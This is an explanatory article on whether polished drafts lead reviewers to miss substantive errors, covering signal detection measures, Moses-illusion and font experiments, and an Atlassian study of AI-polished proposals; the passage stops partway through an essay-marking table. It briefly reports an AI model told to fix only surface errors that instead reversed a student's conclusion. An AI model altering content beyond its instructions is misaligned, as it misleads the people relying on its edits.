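# Does a polished draft make reviewers miss more errors?

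## What polish and error detection mean, and what a fair test needs

Managers, editors, code reviewers and examiners read other people's drafts partly to find mistakes. Psychologists, software engineers and, more recently, employers have studied whether a draft's polish changes how many mistakes these readers find. The question has become more practical because AI writing tools turn rough notes into clean prose in seconds. They fix the spelling and layout but may leave a faulty plan unchanged.

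Suppose an employee proposes a self-help website to reduce requests to the company's IT desk. The proposal covers what the site will contain, who will build it and when it will go live, but not how to get staff to use it. One manager receives the plan as rough notes, with dropped words, abbreviations and a couple of typos. Another receives the same plan, with the same gap, as tidy business prose. The worry is that the second manager will be less likely to notice the gap. This example is modelled on a real test. In Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, a report by the software company's research group, 903 knowledge workers reviewed a proposal with this gap and one other flaw.

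### Polish and substance

Surface polish means the features of a draft that a writer can alter without changing what the draft claims or does: spelling, grammar, layout, wording, tone and, in a program, code style. A substantive error is a mistake in content, such as a false fact, a missing step, a wrong measure or a bug. Most features are easy to classify, but an experimenter who misclassifies the others may end up comparing drafts that differ in content as well as polish.

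Headings are part of layout, so they count as polish, and they can help a reviewer find errors. If the tidy version of the IT proposal has a heading for rollout with nothing under it, the plan is the same as in the notes, but the gap is much easier to see. If the writing tool instead fills the space with a sentence promising "a comprehensive rollout", it adds a new claim, though an empty one, and the two versions no longer contain the same error.

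Changing a hedge can look like a change of tone, but it also changes how sure the author claims to be, as in "the site will cut requests by a third" and "the site may cut requests by a third". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three AI models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. In one condition, the instruction was to fix surface errors and leave the content alone. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. The grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have drawn them into the content. Still, the example suggests that asking a model to "just clean up" test materials can change their meaning.

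A misleading variable name is a substantive error, not a matter of style, even though names have no effect on what a program does. If `x2` holds a delay in milliseconds, renaming it `delay_seconds` leaves the program running exactly as before, but the draft now states the wrong unit.

### Two questions in one

Reviewers might miss more errors in the tidy proposal for either of two reasons. Polish may hide errors, or roughness may prompt closer checking because readers take typos as a sign that the author was in a hurry. An experiment with only a rough and a polished version cannot distinguish these explanations, since either would produce the same gap in errors caught.

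A plain version, with correct spelling but no headings or business vocabulary, can separate the effect of removing typos from the effect of adding finish. Suppose reviewers find a step missing from a plan 60% of the time in rough notes and 45% of the time in polished text. If they also find it 45% of the time in the plain version, the typos were keeping them alert, and a warning that the draft is early might have the same effect. If they find it 60% of the time, the added finish did the harm, and a company would do better to ask for plain text. Roughness could also lower detection if reviewers focus on the typos and never get to the plan.

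### Counting what reviewers find

Researchers who want to know what reviewers miss usually put mistakes, called seeded errors, into a draft so that they know what there is to find. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of the errors that a reviewer reports. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages that a reviewer reports as containing an error. A wrong acceptance is a reviewer's approval of a draft that contains an error. This differs from missing an error, since a manager can notice a missing step in a proposal and approve it anyway, or overlook the step and reject the proposal over its cost. Some papers call a wrong acceptance a false positive, while others use that phrase for a false alarm, which is nearly the opposite.

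A detection rate is of little use on its own, because a reviewer can reach 100% by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells faulty passages from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer objects, whatever the draft contains. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the hit rate, the percentage of correct answers and even the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate all mix the two.

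The theory assumes that each passage strikes the reviewer as more or less wrong, and that the reviewer objects whenever this impression passes a certain line. Faulty passages seem more wrong on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The measure of bias, c, is the distance from the line to the midpoint between the averages. Both come from the two rates:

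d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty passages from sound ones. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that the reviewer objects readily. The sign of c depends on which answer counts as "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting a machine's advice as "yes", so there a negative c means that the person is lenient.

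In an invented example, reviewers of a rough draft catch 60% of the errors and raise false alarms on 20% of the sound passages, so d′ = z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.09. On the polished draft they catch only 45% of the errors. How to interpret this drop depends on the false-alarm rate for the polished draft, and the table shows two possible outcomes.

| Draft | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct verdicts* |
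|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Polished, false alarms also fall | 45% | 11% | 1.10 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Polished, false alarms stay put | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 62.5% |

*If half of the passages contain an error.

If false alarms fall to 11%, reviewers distinguish good passages from bad as well as before but have become more lenient. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ drops to about 0.72, which means reviewers have become worse at telling them apart. A study that used only faulty passages would find the same 15-point fall in detection in both cases. Percentage correct doesn't reliably separate the two either, because it falls from 70% to 67% even when d′ is unchanged.

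In the bottom row of the table, c rises from 0.29 to 0.48 although reviewers object to sound passages exactly as often as before. This is because c measures how far the reviewers' line for objecting is from the midpoint between the sound and faulty passages. The line has stayed where it was relative to the sound passages, but the faulty passages have moved closer to them, so the midpoint has moved away from the line. Reading c together with the raw false-alarm rate is safer.

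The company misses 55% of the errors either way, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies for that would fail if sensitivity had declined. Reviewers who are lenient with polished drafts may only need encouragement to object more, but if they have become worse at telling errors from sound passages, the same encouragement will make them object more to both.

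Leniency can also be sensible. If polished drafts contain fewer errors, a reviewer who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should require stronger evidence before objecting to one. With d′ at 1.1, a drop in the share of faulty passages from a half to a quarter moves the value of c that maximizes correct verdicts from 0 to about 1. If a tool polishes the drafts without lowering their error rate, the same leniency makes verdicts less accurate.

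All of this assumes that reviewers' impressions of sound and faulty passages follow normal curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ shifts with bias, and a change in leniency can look like a change in discrimination. A careful study collects graded answers, such as a rating of each passage from "certainly fine" to "certainly wrong", because they can test this assumption and yes-or-no answers cannot.

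### The ideal design

A fair test uses several documents, because a result from one proposal may not apply to others. Each document has a rough and a polished version of equal length, with the same seeded errors and some sound passages. Before any reviewer sees them, someone who knows the subject compares the two versions claim by claim. The researchers then randomly assign each reviewer a rough or polished draft, labeled as written by a person or by an AI, so that all four combinations are tested. Otherwise, reviewers may take smooth prose as a sign of AI and react to that suspicion, and the researchers would mistake the reaction for an effect of polish.

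A missing step is harder to test for because there is no passage to flag. The test therefore also needs a complete version of the proposal that includes the adoption plan. A reviewer who says the plan is missing from that version has raised a false alarm.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came close to this structure, but with AI models as reviewers. Five models checked recommendations in 19 tasks, such as picking a restaurant that met all of a user's criteria. Each task had a correct recommendation and a faulty one, and the evidence stayed the same. The researchers varied whether a label tied each piece of evidence to its restaurant, and how long and confident an account of the checking came with the answer. Pooled across the models, detection of faulty recommendations never fell below 99%, but false alarms varied widely. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections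 of correct answers rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. An experiment without correct recommendations would have missed this effect.

The near-perfect detection also leaves little room to see whether presentation affects detection. The errors were easy to catch because the evidence against each faulty answer was always on display. A good test needs errors that reviewers catch perhaps half the time. It also needs enough of them per reviewer to make rates of 0% or 100% unlikely, because z has no finite value at those rates. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of passages of each kind, so a reviewer with no false alarms on ten sound passages gets a rate of 0.5/11, or about 4.5%.

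A fair test should also count a human reviewer's comment as a hit only if it identifies the seeded error, so "I'm not sure about this section" should not count. Chen and colleagues similarly checked whether a model that rejected a faulty answer named the criterion at fault, which happened in 98% of catches.

### What spoils a comparison

Length is the easiest thing to get wrong when testing this, because polishing usually adds words. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on 500 words has a minute for every 50. If the polished version is 800 words, the same ten minutes allow about 37 seconds for every 50. Any drop in detection could then come from having less time per word, and in that case shortening the text would remove the drop without making the writing less polished.

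Polishing can also change the number of errors in a draft. Suppose a tool polishes a draft with ten seeded errors and corrects two of them without the researchers noticing. Reviewers still find 60% of the remaining eight, or 4.8 on average. If the researchers divide by ten, they will report a detection rate of 48%, a 12-point drop, even though reviewers did equally well. A tool that adds errors also distorts the results, because reviewers' comments on those errors look like false alarms.

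Mixing different kinds of error can also distort the comparison. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 48 people to proofread passages with equal numbers of spelling, grammar and meaning errors (such as "moon" for "sun"). Participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. If a rough draft had equal numbers of spelling and meaning errors, and a polished one had only the meaning errors, the overall detection rate would fall from 57.5% to 39% at Shafto's rates, even if reviewers were just as vigilant. Shafto also separated finding errors from fixing them by marking the errors in half of the passages. Participants missed 39% of the unmarked errors but wrongly corrected only 7% of the marked ones, so finding errors was much harder than fixing them.

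Some studies measure preference instead of error detection, asking reviewers how good a proposal is, how competent its author is, or whether they would approve it. Polished drafts may well score higher on these questions for reasons unrelated to errors. Processing fluency (how easy a text feels to read) could raise the score, and so could the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves the judgement of another. A reviewer can rate a draft highly and still list every fault in it. A reviewer may also notice a fault but not report it because the document looks finished. Asking a direct question at the end, such as "How will staff find out about the site?", helps to distinguish reviewers who missed a fault from those who noticed it but didn't report it.

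### Relative falls and percentage points

Even a well-run experiment can produce a misleading figure, because there are several ways to report the same change. A fall in detection from 60% to 45% is a drop of 15 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%. The share of errors missed rises from 40% to 55%, a relative increase of about 38%, and the odds of detection fall by about 45%.

Atlassian reports that readers of the polished proposal were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption plan, but doesn't give the detection rates. If the 22% is a relative fall, a starting rate of 60% would drop to about 47%, and 13 more reviewers in every hundred would miss the gap. A starting rate of 20% would drop to just under 16%, and only about four more would miss it. Atlassian does give both rates for the share of reviewers who saw the polished draft as highly finalised, which dropped from 37% to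 21% once the draft carried an "Early Draft" label. That is a fall of 16 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

Percentage points have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how large a change is relative to the starting level. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, participants were 24 points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, though the work was identical. That would be a relative fall of 30% from a base of 80%, but 60% from a base of 40%. Changes in odds also depend on the starting level for their practical meaning. Chen and colleagues estimate that each step up in the detail of the account raised the odds of wrongly rejecting correct work by about 44%. With one such step, a reviewer who had wrongly rejected 20% of correct work would reject about 26%.

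## Psychology experiments on easy and hard reading

Psychologists have mostly studied this subject with trivia questions, puzzles and short passages rather than work documents. These materials are artificial, but they let researchers change how a text looks while keeping its content the same, which is hard to do with a business proposal. People miss errors of meaning even in a single short sentence. It is much less certain that hard-to-read text makes people more careful, and the best-known evidence for this did not replicate.

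### Why polish might matter

Readers may mistake ease for truth. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list print contrast, fonts, handwriting and even a speaker's accent among the sources of processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain how this ease could make a statement seem true. People know that familiar material is easier to read, so they take an easy statement for one they have met before and infer that other people probably believe it and that it may well be true. In one experiment Song and Schwarz cite, people were more likely to believe statements, such as that a certain city is in Chile, when the print colour made them easy to read. In another, people more often accepted a saying as true when it rhymed ("woes unite foes")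 than when it made the same claim without the rhyme.

Good prose can create a halo effect, such as making readers think better of a proposal's budget, even when it is hard to read. *Is less readable liked better?* (Gao, Dera and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which rhyme and similar devices made German proverbs more beautiful to readers but harder to understand. People may therefore believe rhyming sayings because they sound good rather than because they are easy to understand.

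Readers may also assume that someone has already checked a document that looks finished. *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces* compares typewritten and typeset text. People proofread the two about equally well, but they raised more false alarms in the typewritten one. Judges in a follow-up test also thought the same text needed more revision when it was typewritten. The researchers suggest that typewriter letters make a text look provisional, so readers hold it to a stricter standard. This fits the idea that a polished look makes reviewers more lenient, but the extra objections were to passages with nothing wrong in them.

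The opposite view is that surface mistakes use up reviewers' attention, so polishing the draft would help them catch other errors. A reviewer who has corrected a page of typos may also feel that the review is done.

The explanations in the first three rows of the table below all predict that reviewers will find fewer errors in a polished draft. The last column lists possible ways to tell them apart.

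| Possible cause | Errors found in the polished draft | Change that should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers mistake ease for truth | Fewer | Print the polished draft in a hard-to-read font |
| Good prose improves readers' opinion of the content | Fewer, if a good opinion makes them stop looking | Ask reviewers to check each claim separately |
| Readers assume that someone has checked finished-looking work | Fewer | Label the polished draft as unchecked |
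| Surface mistakes use up attention | More | Give reviewers of the rough draft extra time |

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) traces research on this "Moses illusion" back to Erickson and Mattson (1981), who warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still answered 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge.

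According to the best-supported explanation, readers first compare the whole question with what they remember, and inspect the individual words only if this rough comparison turns up a mismatch. The Moses question mentions animals, the Ark and an Old Testament figure who received commands from God, which is close enough to the story of Noah for "two" to come to mind. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, the mismatch was obvious and the illusion disappeared.

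In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. They told some participants to take each question literally and others to ignore small slips. If people were noticing the mistakes and overlooking them, the second group would have had an extra step, but that group found the task easier.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. The options always included "can't say", which was the correct answer to a faulty question. The students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1 and a strong reluctance to object. For 49% of the faulty questions, they gave the answer that would have fitted the undistorted version. Some of these misses were probably due to ignorance, since similar students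 knew the correct name or term only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, people who stood to win or lose money on their answers fell for the illusion only slightly less often, so telling reviewers to try harder may not help them catch many more errors of this kind.

### Hard-to-read fonts and the Moses question

If people miss the error in the Moses question because it feels familiar, a font that makes it feel less familiar should lead them to read it more carefully. Song and Schwarz tested this on 32 undergraduates, who answered two questions set in either black Arial or a grey script font. A separate group had rated the Arial 6.8 out of 7 for ease of reading and the script 4.2. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told participants to write "can't say" for those.

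Of the 17 participants who read the question in Arial, 15 (88%) answered that Moses took two animals of each kind. Of the 15 who read it in the script font, 8 (53%) did. The share who correctly wrote "can't say" was 6% with Arial and 40% with the script font.

The other question, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Here too, 15 of 17 people gave the obvious answer, Switzerland, in Arial, but only 8 of 15 did in the script. The hard font therefore made people give up the obvious answer just as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Nobody called the Switzerland question faulty, so there were no false alarms in the strict sense, but people who read it in the script more often wrote "don't know" or named another country. Song and Schwarz argue that extra attention alone can't explain this, because it should not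 make anyone worse at an ordinary question. They conclude that difficult reading makes people doubt their first answer. Alternatively, a few participants may have misread the grey script, or the two small groups may have differed by chance in what they knew.

In a second experiment, 60 undergraduates answered a question about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although the man in the story is Jonah. The share who said a whale or a fish fell from 47% in the easy font to 23% in the hard one. Neither the rise in "can't say" answers, from 23% to 40%, nor the drop on the Switzerland question, from 63% to 50%, was statistically significant.

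Two groups have since repeated the Moses question, with different results. Meyer and Frederick gave it to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012, and the font made almost no difference. Their results are in an appendix to Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found fewer wrong answers in the hard font. Their study, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, was a student project at the University of California, San Diego. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 52 people online and excluded one who didn't know the story of Noah.

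| Experiment | People | Warned about faulty questions | Fooled, easy font | Fooled, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |

The warning could explain the pattern. A hard font creates doubt, which is useful to people who know that some questions are faulty but may not be useful to people in a fireworks queue who had no warning. If so, the experiments with a warning are the better guide to reviewing, since reviewers know that a draft may contain mistakes. But no single experiment compared people with and without a warning, and the Boston study also differed in its setting and participants.

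The three experiments with a warning are also small, with 143 participants in total. In the original Moses experiment, one person's answer changes a group's result by six or seven percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.05 for that experiment and about 0.08 for the student replication, both higher than the researchers reported with other tests. The Boston result is much more precise. If half of the people received each font, its margin of error allows for a benefit of at most about 11 points, compared with 23 to 35 points in the other experiments.

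### Hard fonts and reasoning

The more famous claim is that hard fonts improve reasoning. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45 of the three on average, against 1.90 for those who read normal print. The researchers suggested that these students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

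Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard font to 0.05 more, so any gain was probably at most about a tenth of the original 0.55. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit.

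They also found a likely reason for the original result. The whole gain came from one problem, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved it, against 16 of the 20 with the hard font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, chance could easily have explained the difference between the fonts.

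Alter and two colleagues later proposed that hard fonts help only people who can solve the problems once they think harder. This is reasonable, because doubting a wrong answer is little use to someone who can't find the right one. To test this, Meyer and colleagues told some participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Among the 2,145 people who then solved all three problems, scores before the hint averaged 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit from hard fonts, whatever the reader's skill with numbers.

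Hard fonts slowed people down a little, from about 50 seconds to 53 for the whole test. Reviewers who spend longer on a rough document aren't necessarily thinking about it more carefully, since some of the extra time may just come from slower reading.

These failures weaken the Moses result but don't refute it. The Moses and maths results both rest on the idea that difficult reading makes people distrust their first answer. But spotting a wrong name takes less work than solving a maths problem, so a reader who merely slows down might spot the name and still get the problem wrong.

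### Errors of spelling and errors of meaning

Proofreading experiments come closer to reviewing, because participants have to search a whole passage for mistakes. Shafto's readers were about twice as good at correcting spelling errors as errors of meaning. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, as they had seven minutes for each passage of about 350 words. The difference seems to arise because a reader can spot a misspelling like "graeter" from the word alone, but has to connect "never" with the sentences around it to see that it should be "always".

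Shafto reviews earlier experiments suggesting that making this connection takes attention. Background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context, but did not affect how well they found spelling errors. In Shafto's own experiment, adults aged 64 to 79 corrected spelling errors about as well as students did, but were worse at correcting errors of grammar and meaning, as expected if those errors take more attention, which declines with age.

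This supports part of the claim that typos distract reviewers from substance. Finding errors of meaning takes attention, so anything that uses up attention could get in the way. But the claim also requires that correcting typos uses enough attention to matter, and none of these experiments tested that. All of Shafto's passages mixed the different kinds of error. Readers given the same passages with the spelling and grammar already corrected might have found more errors of meaning, because they had less to do, or fewer, because nothing put them on guard.

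Readers also notice different mistakes. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023), 211 Danish high-school students underlined the mistakes in texts while reading for meaning. For the most part, they were less likely to notice the kinds of grammar error that people their age often make in writing. Students who said that language errors annoyed them found more. Mistakes in a draft can distract or alert a reviewer only if the reviewer notices them, so the same typos may have a large effect on one manager and none on another.

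Easier reading can also help people find errors. *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, and according to Shafto, familiarity also helps them find errors that depend on context. Familiarity should have made detection worse if readers simply accepted familiar text as true without checking it closely. Readers who already know what a passage is about may have more attention left for checking it.

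Making text harder to read has had mixed effects on proofreading. In the comparison of typewritten and typeset text, a third version with irregular gaps between the letters made proofreading worse. Marsh, Haga and colleagues found a possible benefit of harder text when there was background speech. The speech made participants worse at finding errors of meaning in Times New Roman, but not in Haettenschweiler, a heavy, condensed font, or in text partly hidden by visual noise.

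Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018), in *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, tested whether a hard-to-read font also protects against distraction in word puzzles, such as finding the one word that goes with "dress", "dial" and "flower" (it is "sun"). The font made no difference to the 64 participants when they worked in quiet. When speech was playing, those with the hard font solved more puzzles, but the difference in the font's effect between speech and quiet was not significant (p = 0.09). The hard font may have helped people shut out the speech, which would be useful in a noisy office, but this gives no reason to expect better reviews in a quiet one.

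### What fonts can show about polished drafts

Changing the font leaves every word in place, so researchers can't accidentally fix an error or add a claim. But it affects only legibility, which usually stays the same when someone polishes a draft. The rough and tidy versions of the IT proposal would normally appear in the same font on the same screen.

The experiments also test the opposite effect, whether unusually difficult text makes people more careful than usual. Their easy font is ordinary print, and their hard font is worse than anything a colleague would normally send. An AI tool that tidies notes might make people less careful than usual, and an experiment whose easiest text is plain Arial can't detect that.

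Typos also differ from pale grey letters because they give readers information about the writer. Song and Schwarz expect a font to lose its effect once readers notice it, since they can then blame the font for the difficulty. A reader who notices typos will probably blame the author. Typos could therefore still put reviewers on guard even if no future study finds that hard fonts improve error detection.

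Gao and colleagues separate perceptual fluency, which comes from how a text looks, from conceptual fluency, which comes from how easily a reader grasps its meaning. Other researchers think every kind of ease influences judgement in much the same way. If they are right, the failure of hard fonts is also evidence against an effect of smooth wording. In Gao and colleagues' three experiments, with 513 readers of Dutch poetry, a readable font made people like easy poems more but had no clear effect on difficult ones. The effect of a font thus seems to depend on the text, so a result from one-line trivia questions may not carry over to a three-page plan.

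Wording can also affect whether readers notice an error without making a text feel any easier. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether the statement was true. It fooled 26.5% of people, compared with 52% for the question version. Part of the drop may come from the switch to a true-or-false task, but the position of the name probably matters too, because other researchers have found that the illusion depends on where a sentence directs the reader's focus. A tool that rewrites sentences could make an error harder to notice by moving it into a subordinate clause, or easier to notice by moving it to the front, and font experiments would not detect either effect.

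The Moses question contains a wrong word, "Moses", which a suspicious reader will eventually reach by checking each word. The error in the IT proposal is a missing step, so to notice it a reviewer has to think of what a good proposal would contain and compare the draft with that. Rereading the sentences more slowly, in any font, may not prompt them to do so.

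## The same document in rough and polished versions

The IT proposal comes from an experiment by Atlassian's Teamwork Lab, which seems to be the most direct test of polish on an ordinary work document. The researchers recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers, randomly gave each one of three versions of the proposal, and analysed 903 responses after dropping suspicious ones. The first version was unpolished. The second had "AI polish", which Atlassian defines as corrected grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words. The third was the polished text with the line "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

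All three versions had the same two flaws. They lacked an adoption plan, and they measured success by traffic to the site instead of by a fall in IT tickets. Participants answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who had sent it, and a large language model (LLM) then coded their written answers.

| Measure | Unpolished | Polished | Polished, "Early Draft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing adoption plan | no figure | 22% less likely | no figure |
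| Flagged the wrong measure of success | no figure | 15% less likely | no figure |
| Willing to give feedback | no figure | 18% less willing | back to unpolished level |
| Time spent reviewing | no figure | 62% longer | no figure |
| Agreed that the author put in high effort | about 38%* | 64% | 69% |
| Rated the draft highly finalised | about 15%* | 37% | 21% |

*The starred figures are calculated from Atlassian's ratios. Readers of the polished draft were 1.7 times as likely to see high effort in it and 2.5 times as likely to see it as finalised.

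### How large the effect could be

Atlassian published these results in a short web report without detection rates, confidence intervals or significance tests. The 22% and 15% are probably relative falls, because Atlassian wrote only "%" here but used "percentage points" for differences in points in its study of people who disclosed using AI.

If the 22% and 15% falls are relative, the sample size gives some idea of the unreported detection rates. With about 300 readers per version, the 22% fall would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least a third of the rough draft's readers caught the missing plan. The 15% fall would be significant only if a little over half caught the wrong measure of success. If fewer did, chance could explain the difference. Atlassian writes that reviewers were "significantly" less likely to spot flaws, but doesn't say whether it means statistically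 significant.

Even if the fall is real, it comes from one proposal and one polished rewrite of it. Another run of the same AI tool might have produced a text in which the gap was easier to see. The polished text was also longer, as the reading times below imply, and Atlassian doesn't mention checking whether the added words left the flaws unchanged. Atlassian didn't test a sound version of the proposal either, so we can't tell whether polish made reviewers worse at spotting flaws or just less inclined to object.

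The LLM's coding adds some uncertainty because Atlassian doesn't say how often the model agreed with human coders. Random coding mistakes would usually shrink the difference between the groups, so they can't easily explain it, but biased coding could. Someone who has just read a page of business language may answer in vaguer terms, and the model may be less likely to count a vague remark about "engagement" as a reference to the missing plan.

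The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. In a press release, Atlassian (2026) says it provides AI-powered collaboration software. Its products let users attach a status to a page, and Atlassian's *Add a status to your content* lists the default suggestions as "Rough draft", "In progress" and "Ready for review". The recommended label closely resembles a feature that the company sells. This is a reason to be more careful about the remedy than about the main result, since the finding that AI polish hinders review is unlikely to help sell AI-powered software.

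### More time and fewer flaws

Readers of the polished draft spent 62% more time on it and read it 31% more slowly. Length is reading speed multiplied by time, so the polished draft must have been about 12% longer (0.69 × 1.62 ≈ 1.12). If "31% more slowly" instead means that each word took 31% more time, it was about 24% longer (1.62 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.24).

Suppose the rough draft had 500 words and took reviewers three minutes on the first reading. The polished draft would have about 560 words and take almost five minutes, or 52 seconds per 100 words instead of 36. A lack of time per word therefore can't explain the missed flaws, and reviewers don't seem to have skimmed the polished draft because it looked tidy.

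Business language may have slowed the reviewers down. "Staff can reset own passwords" is quicker to read and more informative than "the platform will empower employees to resolve access issues independently". If so, the polished proposal was harder to read than the rough one, and ease of reading can't explain why reviewers missed its flaws. The wording would be the problem, and a tool that corrected the spelling but kept the plain words might do no harm. Atlassian changed grammar, formatting and vocabulary together, so its results can't separate their effects.

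Reviewers can also read a document slowly without checking it. If they assume that someone has already approved the plan, they may work hard to understand it without asking what is missing. The timing is evidence against skimming, but it doesn't rule out this kind of trust.

The times may be misleading. Atlassian doesn't say whether it used averages or medians, and a few participants who left the page open while they did something else could raise an average a lot. Atlassian also measured both reading and writing time, and if the 62% includes time spent writing answers, the calculation of length doesn't work.

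### What the label restored

Atlassian claims that the "Early Draft" label and the request for feedback "almost entirely" cancel the effect of polish. Reviewers who saw them were as willing to criticise the draft as readers of the unpolished version, and far fewer of them rated it highly finalised. But Atlassian gives no detection rate for the labelled version, so its published figures don't show whether the label helped reviewers find the missing adoption plan.

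Whether the label also restored detection depends on why readers of the polished draft reported fewer flaws. The LLM could only count a flaw if the participant wrote about it, so a reviewer who noticed the gap but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. If many reviewers didn't mention the gap because the plan looked settled, the label probably did restore detection, since people write more criticism when someone asks for it. If they never noticed the gap, the label might only have produced more comments about other things.

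The label always came with the request, so either one alone could have changed reviewers' behaviour. The experiment also had no rough draft with both a label and a request. People may comment more on any draft when the sender asks them to. If so, the rough version would also have drawn more comments with a request, and a gap between rough and polished could remain.

The label made the draft seem less finished. The share of readers who gave it a high finality rating fell to 21%, which is still above the 15% or so for the rough version, but the drop is far too large to be chance in groups of about 300. Atlassian also suggests that the label increases perceived effort, because the share of readers who saw high effort rose from 64% to 69%. But a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five in groups this large.

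The company ends with advice that is more cautious than its headline claim. It tells people who want meaningful feedback that colleagues can read and react to an unpolished version faster and more easily. It recommends a labeled, polished version for people who want a quick review and care less about criticism.

### Managers and older staff

Atlassian reported that polish had little or no effect on how many flaws managers and people aged 46 and over found, but people under 30 and entry-level employees found far fewer in polished drafts. A manager who has approved many proposals probably knows what they should contain, and looks for a plan to win users whether or not the prose is good. A new employee may not know what to look for and may rely more on how the document looks.

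This is plausible, but Atlassian gives no figures for any of these groups, which may be too small to show a difference. If a quarter of the participants were 46 or over, each version would have had about 75 such readers. If half of them caught a flaw in the rough draft, the margin of error on the difference between rough and polished would be about 16 percentage points either way. A relative fall of 22% from 50% is only 11 points, so the older readers could have had the full 22% fall without the data showing it.

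Atlassian doesn't report the proper test, which is whether the effect of polish differs between managers and other staff. Managers are also likely to be older than the people they manage, so the results for age and rank may be a single finding. A company that relied on senior reviewers not to be swayed by polish would be relying on the experiment's weakest evidence.

### Essay marks

Education researchers have compared rough and clean copies of the same text for about a century, because they worried that teachers were marking handwriting instead of ideas. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, pooled 17 papers. In a typical experiment, researchers took a student's essay, made versions with the same content but different spelling, grammar or handwriting, and gave them to teachers or trainee teachers to mark. In other experiments, they typed out handwritten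 essays without correcting the mistakes.

The table gives the average effect in standard deviations. The last column shows how that effect would change the rank of an essay otherwise at the 50th percentile.

| Change to the essay | Comparisons | Effect on the mark | New rank of a middling essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting instead of good | 9 | −0.76 | 22nd percentile |
| Grammar errors added | 5 | −0.56 | 29th percentile |
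| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd percentile |
| Spelling errors added | 5 | −0.38 | 35th percentile |

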